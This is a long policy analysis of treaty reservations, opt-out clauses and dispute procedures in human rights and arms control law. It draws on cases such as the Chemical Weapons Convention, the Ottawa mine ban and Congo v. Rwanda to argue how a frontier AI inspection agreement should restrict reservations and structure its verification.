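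The other is periodic review, in which a committee of experts regularly examines each state's report on its own compliance. States were about 12 percentage points more likely to withdraw a reservation in a year when they were under review. The review may have caused some of these withdrawals. But a government that has already decided to withdraw a reservation has good reason to wait and announce it at the review meeting, where it will earn praise, so the effect of review may be smaller than 12 points.

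Such pressure built up on Pakistan after it joined the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights with reservations, including one refusing to recognise the authority of the Human Rights Committee, which monitors the covenant. Australia and many other states objected to the reservations. In June 2011 Amnesty International and the International Commission of Jurists publicly urged Pakistan to withdraw them, and later that year it withdrew the one on the committee.

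This evidence does not cleanly separate commitment from avoidance, because an evasive government may also withdraw a reservation, once keeping it becomes more embarrassing than accepting the duty. Delay is also a problem for verification. If a state takes ten years to withdraw a reservation, inspectors lose ten years of access and cannot go back to see what a data centre was running in that time.

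### Accepting and refusing complaint procedures

States that refuse a complaint procedure have usually made no reservation, so counts of reservations miss most of them. The human rights treaties allow a rough comparison of opt-in and opt-out procedures.

The Convention against Torture has both an opt-in and an opt-out procedure. Under Article 22, individuals can complain only about states that have declared that they accept such complaints, and fewer than half of the convention's parties have done so. The convention's committee can also open an inquiry into systematic torture on its own initiative. Article 28 lets a state refuse such inquiries when it signs or joins, and only a small minority of parties currently refuse them.

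Both procedures belong to the same treaty, so differences in membership cannot explain the gap. The default probably explains much of it, because a government that does nothing is subject to the inquiry procedure but not to individual complaints under Article 22. Some governments may also object more to complaints, since a complaint can end in a published finding about a named victim, while an inquiry is confidential and requires well-founded indications of systematic torture.

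The civil and political rights covenant has its individual complaint procedure in a separate treaty, the First Optional Protocol, which about two-thirds of the covenant's parties have joined. The protocol has a clearly higher rate of acceptance than Article 22, although both are opt-in procedures for individual complaints, so the default cannot be the only influence on acceptance. All these proportions change slowly, and a drafter who needs exact numbers should take them from the depositary's current lists.

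### The selection problem

States choose whether to join a treaty as well as whether to enter reservations. A study of only the parties therefore covers a self-selected group, which can make a strict treaty look more successful than it is.

Suppose 100 states are considering an inspection treaty. If the text allows reservations, 90 join, and 30 of them exclude inspections. If the text forbids reservations, 60 join, all in full. Inspectors can enter the same 60 states either way, but allowing reservations also brings in 30 more states that accept the treaty's other duties. That version would still look weaker if judged by the share of members with reservations.

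Suppose that 10 of the 30 would have accepted inspections if the treaty had not allowed reservations. A ban on reservations would then produce 70 full members and give inspectors access to 10 more states. The case for a ban depends largely on how many states would respond this way. Counting existing reservations cannot provide that number, because it depends on what states would have done under a different text.

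There is some evidence that strict obligations keep states out of treaties. Across ten human rights treaties, states were less likely to join those with more demanding obligations, and less likely to join them without reservations. Drafters who toughen inspection clauses should therefore prepare for some states to stay out and others to join with reservations.

Selection also happens before anyone signs. When negotiators know that an important government will not accept a clause, they often weaken it for every party. The government then joins without a reservation and is counted as having fully accepted the treaty. Across many treaties, this would make reservations seem rarer and states seem more willing to accept obligations than they were.

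Researchers can correct for part of this. Only a state that has made a reservation can withdraw one, for example, so an analysis of withdrawals covers an unusual group of states. A common remedy is to estimate together what leads a state to reserve and what then leads it to withdraw. This requires a factor that influences reserving but has no separate influence on withdrawing. Analysts have used a country's legal tradition, since common law countries and those with Islamic law make more reservations than civil law countries. The assumption of no separate influence is plausible, but it would be wrong if legal tradition also affected how easily a government could later drop a reservation.

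The remedy does not affect states that never joined. This matters little for the core human rights treaties, because almost every state has joined them. But an agreement on frontier AI might begin with only a few members, and the states outside it could include those whose data centres most need checking.

### What carries over to weapons and AI

Under the rule of reciprocity, a reservation frees the other side as well as the state that makes it. Parisi and Ševčenko (2003), in *Treaty Reservations and the Economics of Article 21 (1)*, use this rule to explain why reservations are fairly rare overall, even though the law favours the state that makes them. Reciprocity may restrain reservations to an arms agreement, but human rights treaties lack this restraint.

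Their argument comes from game theory. Let *b* be what a state gains when a duty applies to the other side, and *c* what it loses when the duty applies to itself. If a reservation excused only the state that made it, that state would avoid *c* and keep *b*, so it would reserve whenever *c* was above zero. All the others would reason in the same way, and the duty would bind no one. If the reservation also excuses the other side, the state avoids *c* but loses *b*, so it gains by reserving only if *c* is greater than *b*.

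The table applies this to a duty to admit inspectors to data centres. The values are invented, and in each row the other state has made no reservation.

| State's position | *b* | *c* | Accepts in full | Reserves, effect on both sides | Reserves, effect on itself only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of two equal rivals | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| Has many data centres, faces a state with few | 1 | 3 | −2 | 0 | 1 |
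| Has few data centres, faces a state with many | 5 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 5 |

The equal rivals do best to accept, provided that a reservation would also end their own right to inspect. The state with many data centres does better to reserve, because it gives up almost nothing by doing so. Parisi and Ševčenko likewise argue that reciprocity works when states are in similar positions and do not know how the treaty will affect them, as with extradition, where either state may later need to request a fugitive. When the positions are unequal and the costs are clear in advance, they expect states to reserve as much as they can unless the treaty forbids it.

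Reciprocity has almost no force in human rights treaties. If a government reserved the right to deny girls an education, the United States would hardly benefit from having the same right. This is a good reason not to use reservation rates from human rights treaties to predict those in arms control treaties between rivals.

A frontier AI agreement could fall on either side of this line. Two leading AI powers that inspected each other would resemble the equal rivals. A treaty with many members would not, because advanced chips are concentrated in a few countries and most parties would have little to inspect. Reciprocity would also have little effect if an international agency carried out the inspections. In these last two cases, the low rate of reservations in security agreements would be a poor guide to the rate in an AI treaty.

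AI duties also differ on Koremenos and Hong's question about partial performance. A limit on the computing power used to train a model is close to their missile example, because a state that respects the limit while a rival does not may be worse off than with no agreement. States therefore have a strong interest in refusing reservations to such a limit. A duty to publish safety evaluations is closer to their child labour example, because another state's partial compliance is still useful. Drafters could accept reservations to that duty with much less harm.

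Koremenos and Hong found serious uncertainty about other states' behaviour in 46 per cent of human rights agreements and 43 per cent of security agreements, a similarity that matters for verification. Outsiders find it hard to tell what happens in a prison without going inside, and much the same is true of a data centre. This gives some support for applying the finding on demanding clauses to inspections, although nobody has shown that governments treat inspectors in data centres as they treat those in police stations.

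Hill's finding on courts is harder to apply to AI. It depends on individuals being able to sue their own government under a treaty, and an AI agreement would probably not give them that right. The companies that own the data centres might still go to court to keep inspectors out. If so, governments with independent courts would again have the strongest reasons to make reservations, and an assessor should be careful about treating those reservations as a sign of bad faith, or another government's acceptance without reservations as a promise of access.

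## Deciding whether to allow reservations

Drafters usually settle in one or two sentences whether states may join a treaty with reservations. They have taken six approaches in weapons treaties and the statute of the International Criminal Court, from omitting the clause to dividing the treaty into protocols that states accept one by one.

### What existing treaties provide

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 and the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 have no reservations clause, so the general rule applies, and states may make reservations that are compatible with the treaty's object and purpose. When Switzerland ratified the Biological Weapons Convention in 1976, it reserved the right to decide for itself which equipment fell under the ban on equipment designed to deliver biological agents for hostile purposes. The United States agreed that nearly all such equipment had other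 uses, but objected that this did not entitle each state to set the limits of the ban. In an AI agreement, a similar reservation would let a state decide which of its chips counted as "advanced", and inspectors would have no agreed total to check.

The 1997 Ottawa Convention, which bans anti-personnel mines, and the 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons forbid reservations to any of their articles.

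According to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Article XXII*, the Chemical Weapons Convention forbids all reservations to its articles, but forbids reservations to its annexes only if they are incompatible with the convention's object and purpose. Article XV of the test ban treaty forbids all reservations to the treaty's articles and annexes, and applies the looser rule to a separate protocol and its annexes. According to the legal analysis on the Federation of American Scientists website, the aim is to restrain states that might try to undermine the treaty and to give the others certainty.

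This division can weaken verification because, in both treaties, the looser rule covers the part that contains most of the detail on how inspectors work. The United States attached its condition on chemical samples to the verification annex, where Article XXII allows some reservations. An AI agreement would have the same gap if it put the rules on which computer logs inspectors may copy in a technical annex that also allowed some reservations.

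The Arms Trade Treaty of 2013 expressly allows reservations that are compatible with its object and purpose. The general rule already allows these, so the provision mainly removes doubt. The Rome Statute, which set up the International Criminal Court, forbids reservations but lets a state refuse one part of the court's jurisdiction for seven years. Under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a state joins a short framework treaty and chooses at least two of its protocols, each covering a type of weapon.

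The table gives one example of a statement made under each treaty.

| Treaty | Rule on reservations | A statement by a joining state | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | No clause | West Germany, 1975: nothing in the treaty may hinder European unification | Interpretive declaration |
| Biological Weapons Convention | No clause | Switzerland, 1976: it will decide which equipment the ban covers | Reservation |
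| Ottawa Convention | None allowed | Canada, 1997: joining operations with an ally that uses mines is not in itself "assistance" | Presented as a reading of a term, but it narrows the ban in practice |
| Nuclear weapons prohibition treaty | None allowed | All parties: whether they have had nuclear weapons, as Article 2 requires | Factual report |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | None to articles; compatible ones to annexes | United States, 1997: no sample leaves the country for analysis | Changes an inspection procedure |
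| Test ban treaty | None to articles and treaty annexes; compatible ones to the protocol | China, 1996: it opposes abuse of verification rights, including espionage | Political statement |
| Arms Trade Treaty | Compatible ones allowed | New Zealand, 2014: it reads "overriding risk" as "substantial risk" | Makes its own duty stricter |
| Rome Statute | None allowed, apart from the seven-year refusal | Ukraine, 2024: no jurisdiction over war crimes by its own nationals | Lapses after seven years |
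| Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons | No clause; states choose protocols | United States, 2009: it may use incendiary weapons near civilians where it expects less harm than from other weapons | Reservation to one protocol |

### Statements under a ban

Governments still attach statements to treaties that forbid reservations. The entry *Verdrag tot verbod van de ontwikkeling, de produktie, de aanleg van voorraden* in Verdragenbank, the Dutch government's treaty database, lists statements by 24 states on the Chemical Weapons Convention and records no objections to them. Thirteen were members of the European Community or its successor and said they would apply the convention in line with Community law. Several other statements concern disputed territory or the status of Palestine.

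A few of these statements could affect inspections. When China ratified in 1997, it said that states must not abuse challenge inspections and firmly opposed any abuse of verification that endangered its sovereignty and security. Pakistan made a similar statement and added that it would never allow its national security to be compromised. Neither country refused any inspection in these statements, and the convention already lets its Executive Council stop an abusive request. But if either government claimed to be the sole judge of what counts as abuse, it would be treating its statement as a reservation, which Article XXII forbids.

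Iran reserved the right to withdraw from the convention if others treated it unequally, disclosed its confidential information or imposed restrictions incompatible with the convention. The convention already allows any party to withdraw on 90 days' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. If Iran was only giving examples of such events, its statement changed nothing. If Iran meant that it could leave on lesser grounds or without notice, it was attempting a reservation.

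Drafters of an AI agreement should expect similar statements about confidential information, because inspectors in a data centre might come close to trade secrets worth billions of dollars. A procedure for investigating leaks and compensating the owners of the secrets would give governments less reason to threaten withdrawal.

Cuba's statement concerns the American naval base at Guantanamo, on land that Cuba says the United States occupies illegally. Cuba claims the right to choose the point of entry for inspectors going to the base. This would give one government some control over when inspectors reach a site run by another. The same problem could arise with a data centre on a foreign base, so an AI agreement should name the state that must admit the inspectors.

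A ban on reservations works better if the treaty also limits declarations. Article 310 of the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea lets states make declarations, provided that they do not purport to exclude or change the legal effect of the convention's provisions. With a similar clause, assessors would still have to judge each statement by its effect, but a state could not argue that the ban covered only documents headed "reservation".

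### How a ban on use became a ban on first use

The 1925 Geneva Protocol prohibits the use of poisonous gases and bacteriological weapons in war. It does not prohibit making or storing them, and it has no inspectors and no reservations clause.

France joined in 1926 on two conditions. The protocol would bind France only towards other parties, and would stop binding it towards any enemy whose forces or allies broke the ban. The Soviet Union and Britain soon joined on much the same terms. *Annex A. Arms control and disarmament agreements* (2022), from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, lists three uses of these weapons that such reservations still allowed: against countries outside the protocol, against coalitions that included such countries, and in response to a party's use of them in breach of the ban.

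Suppose P and Q are both parties and have made France's reservations. If P uses gas, Q may respond with gas. Q's threat to do so is credible only if it has a stockpile before the war, so each state has a reason to build one. If Q's ally R uses gas against P, P may use gas against Q, even though Q has used none. P and Q have therefore promised each other only not to use gas first, and either can lose that protection through an ally's actions. The protocol also gave no one the power to decide who had used gas first, so each government would make that judgement about its enemy during the war.

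The right to retaliate was meant to deter attacks. Fear of retaliation is a common explanation for why the main powers did not use gas against each other on the battlefields of the Second World War, and an unverifiable promise might have restrained them less. But the threat failed in other wars. Iraq had reserved a right to retaliate, but this gave it no legal excuse for using chemical weapons first against Iran in the 1980s, since Iran had not broken the ban.

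It is hard to say how many states made these reservations. SIPRI counted 147 parties to the protocol on 1 January 2022, but says only that "some" entered reservations and that "many" of those have withdrawn them. Any total would also depend on how one counted inherited reservations, which SIPRI calls "implicit". A former British or French colony that declared itself a successor to the protocol took on the reservations in force at its independence, while one that acceded separately did not. A state may therefore have a reservation it never wrote, so an assessor has to check how it joined and when it became independent.

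Ireland withdrew its reservations in 1972, Australia in 1986 and France in 1996, after 70 years. Britain gave up the right to retaliate with biological weapons in 1991 and with chemical weapons in 2002. SIPRI links many of the withdrawals to the reservations' conflict with the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, since a state that may not possess a weapon cannot lawfully keep it for retaliation.

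A government might want to attach a retaliation reservation to a limit on training large AI models, accepting the limit only for as long as it judged that its rivals were complying. It would then have good reason to keep chips, electricity and staff ready for a larger training run. Inspectors who found these could not tell whether the state was preparing a permitted response or a breach. Drafters should expressly prohibit such reservations. If states insist on some protection against a rival's breach, the treaty could let them suspend the limit after a treaty body confirms the breach.

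### Equal duties or more members

The main argument for banning reservations is that every party then has the same duties, so inspectors can apply one standard. If states can instead accept or refuse each of *n* provisions separately, there are 2ⁿ possible sets of duties, which is 8 for three provisions and 1,024 for ten. Most would never occur, but inspectors would have to establish which set applied to the state they were visiting before they could call anything a breach.

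Critics argue that this equality is only formal, because a state that may not make a reservation can still read a clause narrowly or pass a law that obstructs inspectors. The statements on the Chemical Weapons Convention give this argument some support. But it is a poor reason to allow reservations to inspections, because a valid reservation would also deprive the other parties of their remedies for breach.

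One argument for allowing reservations is that a state that objects only to inspections might otherwise refuse to join, and the treaty would lose the state's other commitments, such as reporting accidents or controlling exports. Another is that a state that reserves openly lets the others know what to expect.

The argument that reservations attract more members is weak for a treaty that limits dangerous AI development, because an uninspected member could do more harm than a state outside the treaty. Other members might relax their own intelligence work because that state had joined, and might give it technology and a vote in the inspecting agency. Drafters who want such states as members can at least make the technology and the vote conditional on accepting inspections.

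The argument from honesty is stronger, but a treaty can require honesty without releasing states from the duty. Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention obliges parties to tell the organisation which laws they have passed to implement it. An AI agreement could require each state, before joining, to list every law that might delay or restrict an inspection, and specify that listing a law does not change the state's duties. The other states would learn as much as they would from a reservation. A government that left out an obstructive law would be in breach from the day it joined.

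On balance, banning reservations is the better choice for limits on AI development and for everything inspectors need to check those limits, including the technical annexes. The treaty can allow compatible reservations to other duties, such as sharing safety research.

### The withdrawals from the mine ban

If a ban on reservations drives states out, there should be evidence of it in the recent withdrawals from the Ottawa Convention, which has such a ban. Five of its roughly 165 parties have left. The withdrawals of Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania took effect on 27 December 2025, Finland's on 10 January 2026 and Poland's on 20 February 2026. All five gave the military threat from Russia as their reason.

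These states had joined between 2003 and 2012, so the ban on reservations had not kept them out permanently. A clause allowing reservations would not have helped them in 2025 either, because they would have had to reserve a right to use mines when they joined, before the threat had grown to its present level. Such a reservation would probably have been invalid anyway, since the convention's central aim is to end the use of these mines.

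A better argument for allowing reservations is that they can keep a state in the treaty. Finland might have stayed in the convention if it could have made a reservation for its eastern border. It would then have kept its duties to clear mined areas, help victims and report its remaining stocks each year, all of which ended when it left. But the reservation would have covered the border where Finland was most likely to lay mines, so the other parties would still have received Finland's reports but lost most of the benefit of the ban.

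Ukraine could not free itself by withdrawing while it was fighting Russia, because under Article 20 a state that is in an armed conflict when its six months' notice runs out remains bound until the conflict ends. In July 2025 it instead told the UN Secretary-General that it was suspending the convention's operation. Several parties disputed its right to suspend it.

Ukraine's claim looks weak. The convention has no suspension clause, and its parties promise "never under any circumstances" to use anti-personnel mines. Russia's use of mines does not help Ukraine's case, because Russia is not a party and cannot have breached the convention. Ukraine can argue that a full-scale invasion fundamentally changed the circumstances in which it joined, but the drafters expected wars and wrote Article 20 to keep states bound during them.

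None of the six cases shows that the ban on reservations pushed a state out, because the governments objected to the prohibition on mines itself. The negotiations offer better evidence that strict terms keep states from joining. At the Oslo conference in September 1997, the United States asked for an exception for mines in Korea, among other changes. The conference refused, and President Clinton announced that the United States would not sign. Finland also stayed out for more than a decade, partly because it relied on mines to defend its border.

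The United States asked for an exception in the treaty's text, which the conference could have granted while still forbidding reservations. Such an exception is often the better way to accommodate an important state, because all the negotiators see it and can limit it. An AI agreement could, for example, exempt a named class of small military computers, with an agreed ceiling on their total computing power. If the agreement allowed reservations generally, a state could write its own exemption later, and the others could only object.

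The mine ban also suggests that drafters should give the withdrawal clause as much attention as the reservations clause. Article 20 prevents a state from withdrawing during an armed conflict, which gave Ukraine a reason to look for a way around the convention. Without that restriction, Ukraine could have left after six months, in the middle of a war. A crisis between AI powers might fall well short of armed conflict, so copying Article 20 would not keep inspectors in place when they were most needed. A longer notice period, with inspections continuing until it ended, would do more to keep them there.

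### Opt-outs that expire

Article 124 of the Rome Statute lets a state accept the treaty in stages. On joining, a state may declare that for seven years it does not accept the International Criminal Court's jurisdiction over war crimes committed by its nationals or on its territory. Its duties concerning genocide and crimes against humanity still start at once.

Only three of more than 120 parties have used the article. France, which had pressed for it in the negotiations, made the declaration in 2000 and withdrew it in 2008, a year early. Colombia's declaration expired in 2009. Ukraine made one when it ratified in 2024, but limited it to Ukrainian nationals so that the court could still prosecute Russians for war crimes in Ukraine. In 2015 the parties voted to delete the article, but the deletion takes effect only after seven-eighths of them ratify it, and too few have done so.

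The article's main advantage over a reservation is that the exemption ends without a further decision by the government. Few states used it, which suggests that few would abuse such a clause, although France and Colombia both avoided the court's scrutiny of their war crimes for years.

Seven years would be far too long for AI, since a developer could train several generations of models in that time. Some states might reasonably need a few months to separate secret military work from the parts of a data centre that inspectors will visit. If drafters allow such a delay, they should make the duty to keep records begin on the first day. Inspectors could then examine the earlier period once they were admitted. A combined clause might read:

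> No state may make a reservation to this Agreement or its annexes. On joining, a state may name a facility and postpone inspections of it for up to six months. The state must preserve that facility's operating records from the date of joining. No other statement made on joining changes a state's duties.

The clause covers both the articles and the annexes, and prevents a state from using a declaration to avoid them. Its weakness is that a state could move sensitive work to the named facility during the six months. Seals or remote monitoring could reduce that risk if the state accepts them from the start.

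### Optional protocols and the autonomous weapons talks

A treaty made of separate protocols lets states accept some subjects and leave others. The United States joined the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons in 1995 with two protocols, and added three more in 2009. This works best when each protocol is useful on its own, as a ban on blinding lasers is even if a party has not accepted the rules on incendiary weapons. But without inspections, the other parties cannot check whether a state is meeting its duties under the main treaty. Drafters should therefore not put AI inspections in an optional protocol merely to settle the rest of the text sooner.

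The convention's parties have spent more than a decade discussing autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets with little or no human oversight. Their review conference in Geneva ended early on 21 November 2026. It asked a group of government experts to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" within two years, but did not adopt a protocol, open negotiations on one, or impose new duties on any state. The experts will also recommend the instrument's legal form, including whether it should become a binding protocol, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

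This was a modest advance on the group's previous task. Its 2023 mandate, quoted in a report by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA, 2025), was to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument" without prejudging the instrument's nature. The group adopted its final report on those elements on 4 September 2026, according to its chair's remarks in a UN transcript of a preparatory meeting. The experts now have to produce the instrument itself, but states have still not decided whether it will be binding.

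Many governments had wanted more. In October, seven countries proposed 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027, according to *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026). *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) describes a slower plan from Peru's ambassador, Elmer Schialer, with 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) covers the conference itself and how the wording changed.

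| Stage | What the experts would do | Legal form |
|---|---|---|
| Schialer's plan, 23 October | Negotiate | Draft protocol |
| Friday afternoon, 20 November | Negotiate | "Framework protocol" |
| Friday night | Negotiate | Protocol, then an instrument with binding and non-binding parts |
| About 2:00 on Saturday | Negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions" | Undecided |
| By 3:30, and as adopted | "Elaborate" an instrument | Undecided |

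Løvold works for Lex International, an advocacy group that wants a treaty, and he relies partly on unnamed delegates for his account of Russia's objections. Other reports support his main points. According to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, the conference president told the Swiss broadcaster RTS that some delegations had refused the word "negotiate". Reuters' *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* reports that about 100 countries backed legally binding rules and that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them.

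Support in the UN General Assembly made little difference because the convention's 128 parties decide by consensus. Any one of them can block an agreement, as the Associated Press explains in WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*. The General Assembly's 2025 resolution, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems*, had passed by 164 votes to 6 with 7 abstentions, and 163 states backed another in committee in October 2026.

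Requiring consensus to adopt protocols removes much of the benefit of making them optional. A state that dislikes a protocol can decline to join it and let the others go ahead, but under the convention's rules it can also stop them from adopting it, or weaken the text until the state no longer objects. The resulting protocol may attract no reservations because it contains little that anyone would want to exclude.

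Supporters of the mine ban faced the same obstacle in 1996, when the convention's parties agreed only to tighten its existing protocol on mines. They negotiated the Ottawa Convention separately and finished it the following year, without the United States, Russia or China. Reuters reports that some observers now want to negotiate a separate treaty on autonomous weapons in the same way. Drafters of an AI agreement could avoid this obstacle by letting a two-thirds majority adopt new protocols that bind only the states that accept them. That rule would suit additional commitments, but a limit on frontier training would achieve little if the states with the most advanced chips stayed out.

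## Deciding which complaint and dispute procedures are compulsory

After deciding which duties every party must accept, drafters must decide how the parties can hold each other to them. Draft treaties often cover this in a single article on "disputes" or "compliance", although that article may have to serve three separate purposes.

Suppose satellite images suggest that an undeclared data centre in state A is drawing enough power to train a large AI model. Inspectors would have to find out what is in the building by counting chips and checking computer logs. Someone may then have to judge whether A has broken the agreement, which could depend on whether A is responsible for a private company that hid the site. An engineer whose manager told her to falsify the logs may also want to report it, or to complain about losing her job.

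Verification depends mainly on finding facts. If A admits the inspectors, the other parties learn what it is doing and can respond, even if A refuses the jurisdiction of every court. If A accepts a court but keeps the inspectors out, the judges will have little to go on beyond satellite images and accusations. The engineer's report is useful to inspectors whether or not she is ever compensated. A formal judgment matters most for its consequences, such as a right to suspend a limit after a rival's breach.

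### How states stay out of court

The International Court of Justice decides disputes between states, but only if they have consented to its jurisdiction. States often consent by joining a treaty with a dispute clause. Article IX of the Genocide Convention lets any party to a dispute about the convention take it to the Court, including disputes over whether a state is responsible for genocide. States that want to avoid the Court make an ordinary reservation to this article.

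The convention on protecting nuclear material, which requires states to guard the material in international transport and punish its theft, lets them opt out of some of its dispute procedures. Article 17, as printed in the United Nations' *Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material* (1987), requires the states in a dispute to consult first. If that fails, any of them can demand arbitration or go to the International Court of Justice. If they cannot agree within six months on how to organise the arbitration, one of them can ask the Court's president or the UN Secretary-General to appoint arbitrators. But when a state signs or joins the convention, Article 17(3) lets it refuse arbitration, the Court or both. Other parties then need not accept the refused procedure in disputes with that state.

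Article 23 of the 2005 nuclear terrorism convention also provides for arbitration and then the Court, but a state cannot refuse one without refusing the other. The table compares five states under the two conventions. It uses the depositary's list of 13 January 2022, headed *Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material*, and a slightly later list in the United Nations' *International Convention for the Suppression of Acts of Nuclear Terrorism*.

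| State | Nuclear material convention | Nuclear terrorism convention |
|---|---|---|
| China | Refuses both procedures | Refuses both |
| India | Refuses both | Refuses both |
| United States | No refusal listed | Refuses both |
| Russia | Refused both, but withdrew the refusal in 2007 | No refusal listed |
| France | Refuses the Court, but not arbitration | No refusal listed |

The United States and Russia moved in opposite directions. The United States ratified the nuclear material convention in 1982. In 1985, after the Court agreed to hear Nicaragua's case against it, the United States gave notice that it was ending its general acceptance of the Court's jurisdiction. The Soviet Union and its allies refused Article 17(2) from the start. Hungary, Mongolia, Bulgaria and Poland withdrew their refusals between 1989 and 1997, and Russia later withdrew its own. An assessor therefore cannot infer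 a state's position on a new agreement from its position on an older one on a similar subject.

Governments react very differently when a state refuses a duty than when it refuses a dispute procedure. When Pakistan joined the nuclear material convention in 2000, it refused both dispute procedures and the paragraph that extends the convention to material in domestic use, storage and transport. Sixteen states and Euratom, the European nuclear energy body, objected to its refusal of that paragraph. The *Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material* list shows no objection to its refusal of the dispute procedures, a refusal that Article 17(3) expressly allowed.

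### Why the Court accepted Rwanda's refusal

In May 2002 the Democratic Republic of the Congo sued Rwanda over mass killings and other abuses on Congolese territory. It relied on several treaties, including the Genocide Convention, which Rwanda had joined with a reservation to Article IX. The International Court of Justice's *Armed Activities on the Territory of the Congo* (2006) summarises Congo's attempts to overcome the reservation and the Court's answers.

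Congo argued that Rwanda had already withdrawn the reservation, because a Rwandan decree of 1995 withdrew all its reservations to international instruments. The Court replied that a decision in national law does not withdraw a reservation. Rwanda had to notify the other parties, normally through the UN Secretary-General, and there was no evidence that it had. In 2005 Rwanda's justice minister told a UN commission that Rwanda would "shortly" withdraw its remaining reservations. The Court accepted that a justice minister could sometimes bind her state, but noted that this statement did not mention Article IX or give a date.

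Congo also argued that the ban on genocide is a peremptory norm, a rule from which no state may depart, so Rwanda could not block a case about it. The Court agreed that the ban is a peremptory norm, but held that this status does not give the Court jurisdiction, which always depends on consent.

Congo's last argument was that the reservation defeated the convention's object and purpose. The Court said that the reservation excluded only one method of settling disputes and did not affect Rwanda's duties concerning genocide. It added that Congo had not objected when Rwanda made the reservation. The Court found by fifteen votes to two that it had no jurisdiction, but stressed that states remain responsible for their breaches whether or not they accept its jurisdiction.

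This reasoning is sound but limited, since a duty that no court can apply may do little for the victims. Judge Koroma, who dissented, considered Article IX crucial to the convention's purpose and pointed out that it is the only provision that refers specifically to a state's responsibility for genocide.

Five judges who voted with the majority argued in their *Joint Separate Opinion by Judges Higgins, Kooijmans, Elaraby, Owada and Simma* (2006) that a reservation is not automatically acceptable just because it concerns procedure. They gave the example of a state that accepts the duties in the civil and political rights covenant but refuses to report to its monitoring committee. That refusal could defeat the covenant's purpose, because the committee's examination of reports is central to how the covenant works. The judges asked the Court to reconsider reservations to Article IX as well.

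On this view, a state could refuse the Court's jurisdiction in an AI agreement but not the inspecting agency's authority. The distinction suits verification well, but it comes from a separate opinion and the Court has not adopted it as a general rule. Drafters should therefore write it into the agreement.

The Court has since become quicker to dismiss such cases. In March 2025 Sudan sued the United Arab Emirates under the Genocide Convention and asked for provisional measures, which are urgent orders that apply until the Court decides a case. The Emirates also had a reservation to Article IX. Two months later the judges rejected the request by fourteen votes to two and removed the case from their list by nine to seven, according to the International Court of Justice's *The Court rejects Sudan’s Request for the indication of provisional measures* (2025). Congo's case had stayed on the list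 for almost four years. The close vote on removal suggests that the judges disagree about how quickly a reservation should end a case. The reservations also remain controversial, and the University of Birmingham's *From Rwanda to Sudan* criticises how the 2006 decision treated the convention's purpose and state practice.

Congo's case also shows that a dispute clause can fail to give the Court jurisdiction even without a reservation. Under Article 29 of the convention on discrimination against women, a state must try negotiation, then request arbitration, and then allow six months for the parties to agree on how to organise it before going to the Court. Congo had protested repeatedly about Rwanda's conduct, but could not show that it had tried to negotiate about that convention or had proposed arbitration. The Court therefore had no jurisdiction under Article 29 either.

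In a dispute over AI training, a six-month wait would give an operator plenty of time to delete its logs. If drafters include a court, they should let it order a state to preserve logs and hardware from the day another state files a complaint, even if negotiations are still under way.

### Complaints to a council

The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors and no clause for taking disputes to court. Under Article V, parties consult each other about problems. Under Article VI, a party that believes another is in breach can complain to the UN Security Council and should include its evidence. All parties promise to cooperate with any investigation the Council starts.

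In 2022 Russia became the first state to use Article VI, alleging that laboratories in Ukraine were doing prohibited biological work with American support. It had first called a consultative meeting in Geneva under Article V, which ended in September without agreement on whether the allegations had merit. Most participating states rejected them, according to The Trench's *Russia's apoplexy over biological research*. In October Russia sent the Council a 310-page document containing its complaint and a draft resolution (Lederer, 2022).

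The draft would have set up a commission of all fifteen Council members, with a report due by 30 November. In the vote on 2 November, Russia and China voted in favour, the United States, Britain and France voted against, and the other ten members abstained. A resolution of this kind needs nine votes in favour and no veto (Security Council Report, *Ukraine*, 2022). The draft received only two, so it would have failed even if no member had voted against it.

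The United Nations' *Security Council Rejects Text to Investigate Complaint* (2022) records the members' reasons. Several said Russia had produced no credible evidence. Mexico added that a commission could not realistically investigate and report in 28 days, and the United Arab Emirates wanted broad agreement on when and how to use Article VI. Norway objected that the complaining state had written the resolution itself. Heimerback (2022), explaining Norway's vote in *SC*, said the country abstained to protect future requests made in good faith. China, by contrast, said Russia's questions in Geneva had gone unanswered and an investigation was reasonable.

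The result is little evidence of how the Council would treat a well-founded complaint, because most members thought this one was weak. But it exposes a flaw in the procedure. The Council wants convincing evidence before it starts an investigation, but a state without access to the laboratories may need an investigation to get that evidence. No independent body collects facts between the complaint and the vote. India and Brazil both called for a binding verification protocol during the debate.

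The veto makes this worse. The UN Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain from some votes on its peaceful settlement. Russia and the United States both voted on Russia's draft, although this rule arguably covered that vote. Under an AI agreement with the same procedure, the five permanent members could block investigations of themselves and their allies. Two of them, the United States and China, are the leading AI powers.

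The Chemical Weapons Convention gives the parties more ways to get an answer before anyone has to prove a breach. Its clarification procedure, in Article IX, works as follows:

1. A state with doubts about another's compliance can question it directly, and must receive an answer within ten days.
2. It can instead ask the convention's Executive Council to obtain the answer. The Council forwards the request within 24 hours, and the other state again has ten days.
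3. If the answer is inadequate, the Council can have experts examine the available information and write a factual report.
4. The state that asked can then request a special session of the Council. If its doubts remain after 60 days, it can request a special session of all the parties.

A state can request a challenge inspection without first completing the clarification procedure. This matters because that procedure gives nobody access to a site, and a government can meet every deadline without saying anything useful. In October 2021, 45 states questioned Russia about the poisoning of the opposition politician Alexei Navalny. Russia replied on time, but the states complained that it had not answered their questions.

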